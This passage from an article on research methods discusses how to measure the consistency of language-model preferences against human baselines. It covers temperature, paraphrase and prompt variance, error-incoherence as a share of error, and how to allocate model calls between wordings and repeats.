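Temperature still affects the comparison, because lowering it can turn a small change in the scores into a large change in choice probability. One solution is to find the temperature at which the model contradicts itself on exact repeats as often as people do, and then compare the other rows. This won't work for models that accept only one temperature. A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves in everyday use should test it at the temperature its users have.

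Researchers also need to give people and models the same paraphrases, since some kinds of rewording change results more than others. When Camuffo and colleagues reworded an instruction for labelling texts, replacing words with synonyms changed the model's results by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance, while turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points.

The choice of questions matters for a similar reason. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models' labels generally varied more between prompts for texts that human coders disagreed about, though the pattern differed between models. A model tested on clear cases could therefore look more stable than people tested on ambiguous ones. Giving people and models the same questions avoids this problem and also lets the researcher check whether their answers vary on the same choices.

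### Psychological tests with a human baseline

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) carried out part of such a design in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. GPT-5 reworded every item, and two researchers corrected the rewordings. The models answered the original and reworded items at their default temperatures, in five runs with different random seeds. For comparison, 144 people in the United States also answered both versions.

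Jung and colleagues measured consistency as the share of answers that stayed the same. They also reversed the answer scale for the models, so that it ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the 17 models.

| Questionnaire | Answers unchanged after rewording | Answers unchanged after reversing the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 41% to 74% | 19% to 91% |
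| Racism | 33% to 88% | 0% to 90% |
| Moral values | 41% to 85% | 40% to 72% |

After rewording, most models' consistency was within the human range. The exceptions were all on the racism questionnaire, where Google's Gemma 3 1B and 4B fell below that range in all five runs, Llama 3.1 8B in three, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, in one.

This human range is easy to fall within. Jung and colleagues used a standard rule for spotting outliers, which sets the lower limit well below the scores of most people:

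lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of people score below Q1 and a quarter score above Q3. If people's scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in 300 would fall below the limit. A model can therefore pass despite being less consistent than almost everyone, as Llama 3.3 70B did on the sexism questionnaire with only 41% of its answers unchanged. The racism questionnaire has eight items, so one changed answer moves a person's score by 12.5 percentage points, which tends to widen the range.

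The study also did not have people answer the same wording twice, so its human baseline combines the effect of rewording with the inconsistency people would have shown anyway. The models' figures have the same problem, but the researchers could use the five runs to estimate how much the models' answers varied without rewording.

Jung and colleagues didn't test people on the reversed scale. They expected nearly all answers to stay the same, because earlier research had found that the order of a scale has little effect on people. That standard is too strict for a model that samples its answers, since some would change even if the order had no effect. But noise probably doesn't explain the lowest scores. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on the racism questionnaire, perhaps because it gave the same numbers even though their meanings had changed.

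Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their human sample was fairly small, and that people may have remembered their first answers because they saw both versions in one session. They also found that the questionnaires predicted models' behaviour poorly. Models with lower scores for sexism and racism tended to show more bias in practical tasks, such as writing reference letters and recommending neighbourhoods. A model may therefore answer these questionnaires as consistently as people do and still behave quite differently from what its answers suggest.

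### Decisive models and stable ones

Comparisons between models can go wrong in a similar way, because one model can be less noisy than another without being less sensitive to wording. Mazeika and colleagues measured the decisiveness of 23 models by the average confidence of each model's choices. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, were more decisive. They interpret this as a sign that more capable models have preferences about more of the outcomes, but caution that those preferences could be "merely random arrangements".

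Because the measure pools both orders of the options, a model that always answered A would count as undecided. The measure doesn't similarly penalise a model for changing its choice when someone rewords the question. Separate tests of rewording covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, too few to show whether more capable models are more stable under rewording.

Two imaginary models show how much this could matter:

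| Model | Chance of picking the library | Confidence under one wording | Sampling variance | Prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 70% under every wording | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Decisive | 98% under half the wordings, 2% under the rest | 98% | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Under a new wording, predicting that the hesitant model will choose the library would be right 70% of the time, while no prediction about the decisive model would do better than chance. A study that used only one wording would still conclude that the decisive model has the clearer preference.

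A model could be more decisive simply because the gaps between its scores are wider. If training multiplied every score by four, the effect on one-token answers would be the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25. The model would become more decisive, but any wording that reversed its choice before would still reverse it. The claim that capable models have more stable preferences therefore also needs evidence that rewording reverses their choices less often.

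### Bias, variance and the correct answer

Hägele and colleagues used a different measure and found that capable models are sometimes less coherent. For tasks with a known target, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average.

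Their coding test is the easiest example to follow. Models fixed faults in real software, and automated checks tested the results. If a model's code passes a particular check in a share p of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Dividing the variance by the total error gives p. For a single check, error-incoherence is therefore the same as the pass rate:

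| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

When a model's success rate on a single check improves from 50% to 90%, it fails less often and varies less, but its error-incoherence rises. Across a set of checks, the measure gives more weight to those the model often fails, so it doesn't have to rise with overall success. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula for error, but the squared-error version gave similar results.

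#### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models all had higher error-incoherence on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, which could explain part of this. But when the researchers divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, even though its accuracy was similar.

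Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the extra budget helps models notice and correct mistakes. Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged.

Results by model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions as they grew. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

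Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute the conclusion about size. They reanalysed the raw data and found the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency. Both results can be right, because variance can fall while its share of the error rises, as happens when a pass rate rises from 50% to 90%.

Graham and colleagues also argue that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or the model is indifferent. To exclude both, they wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and asked each one 20 times. Another model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Leading Claude and GPT models held a single position in all 20 answers for 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Models that researchers had trained on narrow data, such as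 insecure code, were usually much less consistent. Because the questions were designed to exclude indifference, the high scores are weak evidence of how consistently models make choices such as whether to prefer a library or a pool.

#### Which randomness counts

The variance that Hägele and colleagues measured has different sources on different tests. For MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they used ten random sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so the variance includes prompt variance. For the coding and safety tests, they ran the same task 30 times, which leaves only the randomness of the run. A difference in incoherence between MMLU and the coding test could therefore come partly from the changing examples. Having three answers per set would let researchers estimate prompt variance and run randomness separately on MMLU and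 GPQA.

#### Preferences have no target

Bias has no meaning without a correct answer. Suppose a model picks the library over the pool 70% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.7 if a researcher calls the library correct and 0.3 if she calls the pool correct. The answers and their variance are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from her choice of target.

For a preference, she can use the model's own average across wordings as the reference point and split the variation around it into sampling variance and prompt variance. The prompt's share of the total is 0 for the coin-flipping model, 0.64 for the leaning model and 1 for the wording-driven model. Like error-incoherence, this share can rise just because the other part of the variation has shrunk, so she should report both variances too.

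Hägele and colleagues faced the same problem with open-ended safety questions. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how much the lists varied. The variation usually grew as the models reasoned for longer. This method doesn't require a correct answer, but the measured variation also includes differences in the reasons given for the same choice.

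### How to divide 80 calls

More wordings usually improve an estimate of a preference more than extra repeats do. Suppose a researcher can afford to ask a model about one pair of options 80 times. With V wordings and K answers to each, the rule that Messing uses to plan studies reduces to

error variance = prompt variance / V + sampling variance / (V × K)

The leaning model has a prompt variance of 0.16 and a sampling variance of 0.09. The table shows four ways to use the 80 calls. The typical error is the square root of the error variance, in percentage points.

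| Plan | From the prompt | From sampling | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 80 answers | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.161 | 40 points |
| 8 wordings, 10 answers each | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 15 points |
| 40 wordings, 2 answers each | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 7 points |
| 80 wordings, 1 answer each | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 6 points |

Every row uses the same total number of calls, so the sampling part is the same and only the number of wordings changes the result. The rule assumes that each wording is an independent sample from the set the researcher cares about, so 80 nearly identical paraphrases would help much less than the last row suggests.

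For a given number of answers, asking each wording once gives the most precise average, but it can't separate sampling variance from prompt variance. If each wording were asked twice, the leaning model's two answers would disagree 18% of the time. Half of that rate is the sampling variance, 0.09, and subtracting it from the total variance of 0.25 leaves a prompt variance of 0.16. Asking 40 wordings twice instead of 80 wordings once raises the typical error by only about one and a half percentage points.

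A small pilot study can provide these estimates before the main experiment. For a rough idea of which source is largest, Messing recommends at least 30 items, two wordings and three repeats, or about 180 calls. In a preference study, the items would be pairs of options. Usable estimates of each variance need at least three wordings and five repeats. Messing warns that even with three wordings, ordinary 95% intervals may contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time.

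More repeats make sense when good paraphrases are expensive. Someone has to write each one and check that it asks the same question. For a fixed budget, the best number of answers per wording is

K = √((sampling variance / prompt variance) × (cost of a wording / cost of a call))

If a new wording costs as much as 100 calls, the researcher should ask the leaning model each wording of its question seven or eight times. If a new wording costs no more than one call, she should ask each wording once, apart from the repeats she needs to estimate the variances.

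Messing's results show how quickly repeats stop helping. In the MMLU experiment, dividing the calls according to the estimated variances halved the typical error of single-prompt testing at the same cost. For the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings, with no repeats, would lower the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would lower it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost of the single-judge design. Most of the cheaper design's benefit probably comes from the extra judges, since scores varied much more between judges than between wordings.

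### What to report

A study that compares preferences between models, or between models and people, should report:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the model reasoned first
- the full text of every prompt variant, who wrote it, and how they checked that it asked the same question
- the number of wordings and the number of answers to each, along with the choice probability for each wording and option order
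- sampling variance and prompt variance as separate figures, with their margins of error and the scale used
- the share of ties, refusals and invalid answers, and how results differ between close and distant options
- for people, each person's rate of disagreement on exact repeats, the time between repeats, and what they did in between
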